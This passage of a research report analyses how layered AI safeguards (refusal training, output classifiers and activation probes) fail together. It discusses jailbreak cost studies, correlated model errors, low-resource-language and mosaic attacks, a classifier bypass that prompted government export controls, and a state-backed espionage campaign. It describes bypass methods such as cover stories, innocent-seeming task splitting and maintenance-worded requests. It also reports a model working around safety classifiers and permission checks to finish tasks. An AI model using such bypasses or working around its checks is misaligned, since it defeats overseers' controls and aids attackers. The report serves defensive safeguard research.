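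The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of breaking either model, calculated from a search of a certain size that found no successful attacks. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure for the same safeguards. FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker already has its software, so the dollar figures are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

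A zero also doesn't mean that no harmful answer got through. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per category and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They would usually have dropped an attack that succeeded a quarter of the time. This cutoff makes sense for a study of universal jailbreaks, but a much less reliable attack could be enough for someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

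The test treats each product as a single unit, so it doesn't show which layer stopped a failed attack. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. This is plausible, but the test didn't check it by removing layers. It also didn't measure false refusals, and Fable 5's wide safety margin may account for some of its success.

The expert's knowledge made the search for universal jailbreaks much more effective against two models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert mostly did better in the same categories where random attacks had already done well, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently, with little sign of finding new ones. The expert found no universal jailbreak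 for the other two models.

### Can both results be right?

Zhu and colleagues found an attack that evaded Anthropic's classifiers almost every time, while a FAR.AI study published about three months later found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's flagship model. The results differ mainly because the attackers were different. FAR.AI fixed every attack in advance and excluded methods that adapt to the target's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The strongest attack in Zhu and colleagues' study is one of those excluded methods.

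This is close to the difference between the two formulas at the beginning. FAR.AI's random attacks have to get past all the layers at once, and the attacker learns nothing from a failure. An adaptive attacker uses each result to choose the next attempt, and can therefore break, with fairly little effort, a system that random attacks would almost never beat.

The two studies also tested different models. Zhu and colleagues attacked the classifiers around Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while FAR.AI tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards between these versions. Neither study tried the adaptive attack on Fable 5, so we can't tell from the leaderboard whether it would have worked.

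The studies agree where they overlap. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks, mainly fixed attacks of the same general kind as FAR.AI's. Only a few got past the classifiers more than half the time, and most of the others hardly ever did. Both studies suggest that Anthropic's layered safeguards stop most attacks that could be copied from the internet, and the earlier study adds that a skilled team with an automated search could still get past the classifiers.

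The two studies also define success differently. FAR.AI counted detailed, relevant answers to harmful requests, which measures joint failure directly. The other study counted unblocked exchanges, an easier standard to meet, so its evasion rate could have been higher than FAR.AI's success rate even if both teams had run the same attack on the same model.

### How long experts need

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

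Seven hours is a big improvement on 10 minutes, but it isn't long for somebody planning a serious attack. At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are for different systems, and the newer systems may well take experts longer. Still, the comparison shows why a price based on random attacks is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would spend.

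These times come from a few tests by one very experienced team, so they are only a rough guide. Xander Davies, who works on the institute's tests, called time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, which gives times of about 30 minutes to five hours for recent models from different companies. Davies attributes the progress to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, including separate classifiers, and sees little sign that models become much harder to jailbreak just by getting smarter. In a public competition that the institute helped run, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

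Davies also compared two universal jailbreaks of the same model. One for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Companies often build their monitoring for only a few dangerous subjects, so this thirtyfold gap may be the best available hint of how much an extra layer adds against an expert. In the simple example with two equal layers, searching the second layer separately would only double the work. The larger gap here could mean that the classifiers were harder to beat than the refusals, or that the layers were difficult to search separately. The company may also have trained the model to refuse biology requests more firmly, in which case the extra layer explains only part of the gap.

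## What causes could both layers share?

An attacker with enough tries can get past both layers even if they have nothing in common. But a model and its classifier also miss many of the same requests when nobody has tailored the wording to get past them, as Karne found with Gemma 4. Calling those requests difficult doesn't explain why the same ones are hard for both.

Each of the four reasons hospital checks fail together has a possible counterpart in a model and its classifier. In the table, "measured" means researchers have seen the cause affect more than one layer, though not necessarily on the same requests. "Plausible" means there is evidence for the separate steps but not for the joint result, and "speculative" means the case rests mainly on argument.

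| Possible common cause | Hospital counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A harm missing from the policy behind both layers | Same wrong information | Plausible |
| A classifier built from the model's own family or trained on its text | Same wrong information | Plausible |
| Languages with little training data | Same wrong information | Measured, mostly in smaller models |
| Specialised fields | Same wrong information | Plausible |
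| Harm spread over many innocent-looking requests | Same wrong information | Plausible |
| Weaker refusals because a classifier stands behind the model | Each check as a reason to relax | Speculative |
| One grader or test set for both layers | One decision behind both failures | Measured, in one experiment on an old model |
| Loosening both layers after complaints about false refusals | Ignored alarms | Speculative |

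### One policy and one family of models

Refusal training and classifier training both start from a written account of what counts as harmful. If the same people write both accounts, a harm they didn't think of may be missing from each. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a single Safeguards team with experts in policy, enforcement and engineering. Having one team helps to keep the layers consistent, but it also means that one omission could affect both. The overlap studies so far would probably not detect such an omission, because they mostly use standard categories of harm that any policy covers.

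A classifier may also inherit mistakes from the model it monitors. Anthropic built its first prototypes by fine-tuning Claude on examples that another version of Claude had written. If Claude wrongly treats a dangerous procedure as harmless, the classifier could pick up that error from both its initial weights and its training data.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and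 their departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second, where a shared architecture added another 8 points. Accuracy mattered more than company on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often.

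These percentages don't transfer directly to safeguards. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and checked whether they picked the same wrong option. A safeguard facing a harmful request can be wrong only by letting it through. Two safeguards that are both wrong therefore always agree, and a developer instead needs to know how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to this. It builds on an older statistic, error consistency:

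$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. When two layers fail equally often, $\kappa$ equals the correlation $r$ in the formula for joint failure.

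Goel and colleagues refined this statistic to account for which answers each model preferred, and applied it to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other companies' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

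Both studies use questions with known answers, so they mainly test whether a system can recognise harm. A classifier and a model with the same gap in their knowledge of chemistry could both miss a dangerous procedure. But multiple-choice tests don't measure how easily a jailbreak suppresses a refusal once the model has recognised the harm, so they are weak evidence about many jailbreaks.

There is less evidence from safeguards themselves. *TRACE* (2026) reports that classifiers fine-tuned from Qwen models generally detected unsafe content better than similarly sized classifiers built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. This suggests that a classifier inherits abilities from its base model, and presumably gaps too, although the classifiers also differed in their training data. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the most closely related safeguards were two probes that read the same network and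 were trained on the same examples. Their failures were more correlated than those of any other pair, but only slightly more than the results of two attacks on the model with no safeguard.

### Languages, specialised fields and scattered requests

Language is the best-documented weakness the layers share. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers and chat models on prompts in ten African languages and on the same prompts in English. Native speakers labelled each prompt safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the specialised classifiers scored 53% or less on F1, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms. About half the prompts were unsafe, so guessing would score around 50%.

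Chat models also handled the prompts less safely in African languages, though the size of the drop varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score fell from 76.0 in English to 32.2, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 87.5 to 68.5. The score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger commercial model, fell only from 98.8 to 96.7. If a small open model is paired with an off-the-shelf classifier, both layers are therefore likely to be weak in these languages. But the scores are averages, so they don't show how often both layers fail on the same prompt.

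Azime and colleagues often saw "incidental non-assistance", in which a model gave no help because its reply was garbled or incomplete. A simple test would count this as a refusal. These failures prevent harm only while the model is bad at the language, so a more fluent model could be more dangerous unless it also got better at refusing.

An unfamiliar language doesn't always make a classifier miss harm. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards, models that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. They translated the user's instructions into five languages and left the 1,220 actions unchanged, so any consistent change in a guard's verdict came from the language. Across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion weights, translation changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts for French and 4.4% for Amharic, beyond the guards'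 normal variation.

The guards made different kinds of errors. One with 9 billion weights caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks when the instructions were in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion weights caught as many attacks as before, but several blocked more harmless actions, which is a nuisance to users but doesn't let harm past both layers. The leading commercial guards shifted by at most about a percentage point, although the researchers tested some of them only in German, French and Turkish.

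Classifiers also did worse in tests in Southeast Asian languages. The 20 classifiers in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) scored an average of 5 to 6 points lower than in English when judging prompts. In *SEA-Guard* (2026), Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, scored 67 in English and 48 in Burmese, on a scale where 50 means it can't distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The gap may be smaller for chat models in widely used languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human ratings, reports that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest.

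Specialised fields are a less certain case. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 classifiers in eight domains and found that their strengths differed. IBM's Granite Guardian classifiers, for instance, did well on the formal language of finance and human resources. A developer may therefore be able to find a classifier that is good where the model is weak.

Chat models can make very similar mistakes in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. This last measure is closer than a vote to how a safeguard stack works, because one layer's objection is enough to block an answer. But the 98.4% is not very reassuring, since 15 models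 guessing at random would include a right answer on about 99% of four-option questions. The results also may not carry over to decisions about refusing, because the test measured legal knowledge.

Mosaic prompts, which split a harmful goal into many innocent-looking requests, get past both layers if each layer evaluates one conversation at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) provides 582 harmful goals for testing monitors that track a series of requests. Each goal is split into 3 to 13 requests, and a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable.

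Even a monitor that stores earlier requests has to link the ones that belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers an attacker who uses accounts that the company can't connect. The company can still block such an attack if ordinary requests arrive in familiar groups, because the attacker's requests will stand out. If ordinary requests also arrive in unfamiliar groups, stricter blocking stops more legitimate users. To test this, the researchers collected 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions.

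### Do developers relax the refusals?

A developer might take less care over a language model's refusals because a classifier also checks its outputs, though the model itself doesn't become less careful. This could let many more harmful requests past both layers, even if their failures are uncorrelated. If refusals and the classifier each miss 5% of harmful requests independently, 0.25% get past both. If the developer lets the refusals weaken until they miss 20%, 1% get past both, four times as many.

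The direct evidence is slight. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. Anthropic does not say in the card's summary or its cybersecurity chapter that it relaxed refusals because it had classifiers. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not say this either. That summary does report some worse responses about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely corrected with new instructions in its chat product while it worked on a fix in training.

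There is also evidence against a general decline. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, which also has classifiers around it, cooperated with misuse less than any other model in its tests.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic relies on classifiers to block some work that the model itself will do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. With the classifiers off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits for known flaws in an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 refused openly malicious coding requests about as often as recent Claude models. A user who admits to a bad purpose therefore faces both layers, while one with a convincing cover story may face only the classifiers. Anthropic discloses this arrangement, so it is a design choice and not evidence that anyone became careless.

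The model can also cause the classifier to fail. During internal use, Anthropic recorded cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Even a classifier that works perfectly on text offers little protection if the model finds a way around it.

Complaints about false refusals could weaken both layers, because a company can raise the classifier's threshold and train the model to refuse less. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, 60 harmless requests were refused by at least one safeguard. That number would have been about 81 if the safeguards' mistakes had been independent, so the mistakes overlapped more than chance would predict. Users are therefore likely to complain about the same topics whichever layer blocked them, and the company might respond by loosening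 both layers on those topics.

Fable 5.1's classifiers block defensive security work less often than Fable 5's did at launch, and the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These facts don't show that both layers now miss some of the same harmful content, because better training can reduce false refusals without letting more harm through.

### One grader for both layers

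Developers can fix only the gaps that their tests reveal. If one grader judges both layers, its mistakes can hide the same gap in each.

Something close to this happened in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, where the automatic grader, itself a safety-trained model, refused to score 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader from another developer judged 167 of the 240 to be harmful. Counting the refusals to grade as safe answers would have lowered the first attack's measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for the bare model and for six of the seven safeguards. The exception was the guard classifier, which had blocked almost everything before it reached the grader.

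The graders also missed harm in answers they did score. A human reviewer judged 494 of 618 answers harmful, while the automated graders flagged 402. The researchers deliberately included answers that were hard to grade, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

A grader that resembles the model may make this worse. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 other models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

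Kim and colleagues found the same bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The judge model overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A grader from the same family as a model and its classifier could approve a harmful answer that both had missed.

A shared bias could also affect the language results. Azime and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the chat models, partly because other candidate judges had blocked some of the material. It gave its highest scores to GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same company. The ranking may well be correct, and people checked a sample of the grades, but a shared bias would be hard to notice in this comparison.

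The choice of test cases can also hide gaps. To test how Fable 5.1's safeguards handle searches for software flaws, Anthropic took real conversations that its monitoring probes had picked out and graded them with a language model. Conversations the probes missed couldn't enter the test. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards also start with a probe, so if it and the monitoring probes miss the same conversations, the test leaves out the cases that would expose the gap. Testing only in English can similarly hide gaps in both layers. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) calls English results a "deceptive ceiling", since some classifiers scored above 97 in English but did worse in African languages.

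Another of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests uses a program instead of a language model as the grader. An automated attacker makes up to 400 calls to the protected model, and the program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal. This avoids a language model's grading mistakes, but few harms outside computing are so easy to verify automatically.

### Why many failures should still differ

The layers have different objectives. A classifier doesn't have to satisfy the user, so jailbreaks that exploit the conflict between helping and refusing should affect it less. This fits the results of Anthropic's first bounty programme, in which the input classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past the model's refusals.

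A classifier built from a language model can still behave like one, so the difference isn't guaranteed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten classifiers and found that some, including Nemotron-Safety-8B, responded to certain attacks by writing harmful text instead of giving a classification. Goel and colleagues also cite work on unlearning, a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed unlearning as a complement to refusal training, but others found that the two worked in much the same way.

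The layers also use different information. An output classifier can flag an explicit answer even when the request was indirect, and a probe can use information that the model fails to act on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied three open models in 23 languages and concluded that when the models fail to refuse, they represent the harm internally but don't act on it. If that is right, a probe might catch harmful requests in a language that a small text classifier handles poorly. The models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may work differently.

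A layer can gain some independence by ignoring part of the conversation. In the test of agent guards, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts with and without the user's request, so translating the request had no effect. But such a guard may miss harm that depends on the request, such as harm expressed in code words.

Results for AI agents suggest that a separate check can prevent some failures that the model's own disposition does not. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compared a guardrail with safety instructions, which work through that disposition, and the guardrail improved scores more for all six models. With the guardrail, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed. The guardrail's failures in the other 121 may have shared a cause with the model's, or the guardrail may have been weak.

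Finally, developers can change a classifier much faster than a model. After someone reported a bypass, Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier, which now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In those cases, a request that had got past both layers now gets past only the model.

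## What has happened in deployed systems?

The bypass that led Anthropic to retrain its cybersecurity classifier also led to government action. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first US government action to limit the release of a leading AI model. Cases like this can expose weaknesses that no test covered, because real users choose the requests. They can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail, because successful refusals and undetected attacks go unreported. Much of the detail also comes from the company whose product failed.

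### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had trained the model to decline dangerous requests and placed classifiers around it, including a cascade for cybersecurity whose first stage was a probe. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

The classifiers were meant to block clearly dangerous work, such as building ransomware, and the riskier kinds of work that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic also made the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block, much wider than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the margin guards against jailbreaks as well as mistakes. A weak jailbreak may get a request past the classifiers, but that request is likely to fall within the margin and do little harm.

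A wide margin works against jailbreaks that lower a classifier's score a little, but a disguise that makes a dangerous request look like everyday programming may lower the score past the whole margin. Because a wide margin blocks more requests, outsiders also have more to get past and will probably report more bypasses, many of them trivial. The developer then has to persuade people that a safeguard can fail without anything dangerous getting out.

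Fable 5's safeguards did well in tests before launch, according to Anthropic's system card. In a public bug bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts to get hacking tasks done by Opus 4.8 behind nearly the same safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. An automated attacker completed 57% of a set of short tasks against Opus 4.8's normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5's. FAR.AI later also failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

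UK AISI got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. The classifiers may also have flagged misuse too late. On a test of building exploits for a browser engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

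Most of this testing used offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a system. It wasn't designed to reveal how much an attacker could learn by asking for ordinary defensive work.

### What Amazon found

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a bypass of this kind within two days. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read their report at Anthropic's request, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 software with known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused one request about the code's security but answered a related one that sounded like routine maintenance, and identified several flaws in doing so. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

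On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

Amazon has said little in public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. Jassy then told the Treasury Secretary that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models were a concern, so the worry may have extended beyond one product's safeguards.

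The Commerce Department denies that a phone call decided the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs its export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless CAISI ran its tests afterward. A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a different explanation, saying that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

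Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. Moussouris joined other security professionals in an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and called the behaviour "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security".

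This is a convincing argument that the bypass did little damage. Anthropic's officials also told the government that the bypass revealed no flaw in the safeguards, but that claim is much less convincing, because Anthropic later listed exploit development among the things the classifiers should block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, mentions only minor flaws that were already known, but the company acknowledged the exploit code in its account of June 30.

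### Which layer failed?

Moussouris doesn't say whether the model or a classifier refused the first request, but mentions a refusal only from Fable 5, although the researchers also tried their requests on Mythos and Opus. If they used Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity classifiers, and it answered, then the refusal came from Fable 5's classifiers, and the model itself would have done the work. In that case, only one layer blocked the researchers, so the incident was a failure of that layer and is little evidence about whether two working layers fail together.

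The repair is consistent with this, since Anthropic announced a new classifier and no change to the model. The figure of over 99% covers the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other wordings. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and the extra false alarms suggest the prediction was at least partly right.

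The repair was quick, but there is little evidence that it made anyone safer. On most interfaces, a request that the new classifier blocks goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, the user may get much the same help as before.

More refusal training wouldn't have solved the underlying problem either. Attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, and Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A conversation often lacks that information or contains only the user's word for it, so the model and the classifier both have to guess from the same text. For Mythos 5, Anthropic deals with this by vetting customers before giving them access.

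Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that in late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and notify the government of malicious activity.

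### How serious is a jailbreak?

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad the bypass was. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score adds up four ratings:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
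- how many different attacks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily somebody could find or obtain it

If the first rating is zero, the jailbreak scores 0. Otherwise the total is the starting score, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

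The Amazon bypass, as Anthropic describes it, would presumably score 0 too. Measuring against existing tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak. But the baseline rises as public models improve, so a bypass can get a lower score without becoming less useful to a criminal. The scale also rates only what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that beats the classifier around a model that would have complied anyway can get the same score as one that beats both the classifier and the model's training. To learn about joint failure, developers would have to record separately which layers failed.

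### An attack in innocent-looking pieces

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

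The operators overcame the model's training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. These were the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory two years earlier.

A classifier that read one exchange at a time would have had as little information as the model. But there may have been no classifier to block hacking requests. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6, a model it released after the campaign, had no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity. The case is therefore good evidence that a cover story can defeat a trained disposition, but it may not show two layers failing together.

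The operators' sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any person could work. A check that looks across conversations can detect this pattern. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, and later improved its cybersecurity classifiers. By then the operators had succeeded against some of their targets. This kind of monitoring can limit a campaign but is unlikely to prevent the first intrusions, because it needs a history of requests.

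Claude's mistakes also slowed the operators. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. These mistakes will probably be less of an obstacle as models become more reliable. Anthropic could see only its own model's part in the campaign, and nearly everything known about how the safeguards performed comes from the company's report.

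### Limits that users couldn't see

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a hidden safeguard against helping rival developers, but withdrew it after protests. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card's original description. When the other new safeguards detected a problem, they passed the request to a weaker model and told the user. The hidden safeguard let Fable 5 answer but made it less effective, through methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or using a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

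Anthropic revised the card on June 11, two days after the launch, so that flagged requests would visibly go to an Opus model. Mistakes by a hidden safeguard are hard to correct because users may have nothing definite to report. A user could complain when a visible classifier blocked the question "What is protein?", but a researcher whose answers got worse without notice would have had no such evidence.

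Hidden limits can also make safety tests misleading. If an outside tester gets a weak answer, the model may lack the ability, its training may have made it hold back, or a safeguard may have altered the answer. The tester can't tell which of these happened, and might conclude that the underlying model is less dangerous than it is.

### Safeguards that may not be switched on

Users may also be unaware that a safeguard is missing. Anthropic reported that it dealt with Fable 5's worse responses about suicide and self-harm largely by changing the instructions in its own chat product. Those instructions don't automatically apply when programmers build the model into their own software through a developer interface.

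If a company that builds an app assumes that every protection comes with the model, nobody may notice that a safeguard is missing until a vulnerable person gets a bad answer. This could be what James Reason called a latent condition, a weakness that sits unnoticed in a system until it contributes to an accident. Testers can make missing safeguards easier to find by recording which interface they used and which safeguards were running.

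### Releasing a model before its filters are precise

Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 without waiting for its classifiers to make fewer mistakes. In the launch announcement, it wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. The broad safeguards limited what people in the affected fields could do with the model. Even after Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards later in the summer, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. A later release would have made everybody wait, including people whose work never set off a classifier, but it would have given Anthropic more time to find bypasses like Amazon's before the public could use the model.

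## How can the layers be built and tested so that they fail differently?

Delaying a release helps only if the developer uses the time to find requests that get past both layers, or to build layers that miss different requests. Whether they miss different requests depends largely on what each layer was trained on and what information it reads. The developer must also decide how much a blocked user can find out about the block.

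### Different models or different information

A classifier from another company adds less independence than one might expect, since Yang found that pairs of AI judges from different companies overlapped about as much as pairs from the same company. Changing what the classifier reads may help more. Cunningham and colleagues compared two external classifiers that read the exchange with a probe that read Claude Sonnet 4's activations. All three learned from the same kind of examples. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak a model, the two external classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly to each other than the probe and the better external classifier did.

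This suggests that reading activations made more difference than starting from another base model. But Anthropic built both external classifiers in much the same way, so a less similar pair might also have agreed less.

A developer may still want an unusual base model or private training data, because both make it harder for attackers to practice on a similar system. When McKenzie and colleagues transferred an attack developed on filters made from Qwen3 to filters made from Gemma 2, it still worked a third of the time. Keeping the classifier private might lower that rate, but it wouldn't stop the classifier from missing the same requests as the model.

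### How to train a probe

Training a probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe must give a score after every token. Suppose a harmless answer and a harmful one open with the same paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe toward predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't set it off. They also gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest averaged scores:

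$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}(y,\, \sigma(\bar z_t)), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $y$ is 1 if the whole exchange is harmful, and BCE is the penalty Anthropic used to train its output classifiers. A token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore score the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer adds a large one.

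The probe worked best when it read every layer of the network. With each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the jailbreak attempts got a harmful answer past the probe. It beat the smaller external classifier and almost matched the larger one, though it flagged more harmless science questions. For a model with 27 billion weights, such a probe needs only about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

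### What a combination gains

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger external classifier worked much better than using either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly and took more compute. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they tested on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

They then ran the external classifier only when the probe's score was suspicious. This combination still let through fewer attacks than the external classifier alone, with about one-hundredth of the compute. In the version that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the probe's score made up 55% of the final score.

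This is good evidence for pairing a probe with an external classifier, but it doesn't show that a probe complements the model's refusals. Karne's results with Gemma 4 suggest that a probe may complement them poorly, because the probes overlapped with refusals more than any text classifier did.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) published miss rates by type of attack, which Littlewood and Strigini had asked for in network security. They tested probes on requests for hacking help sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the probes with the same model instructed to act as a classifier.

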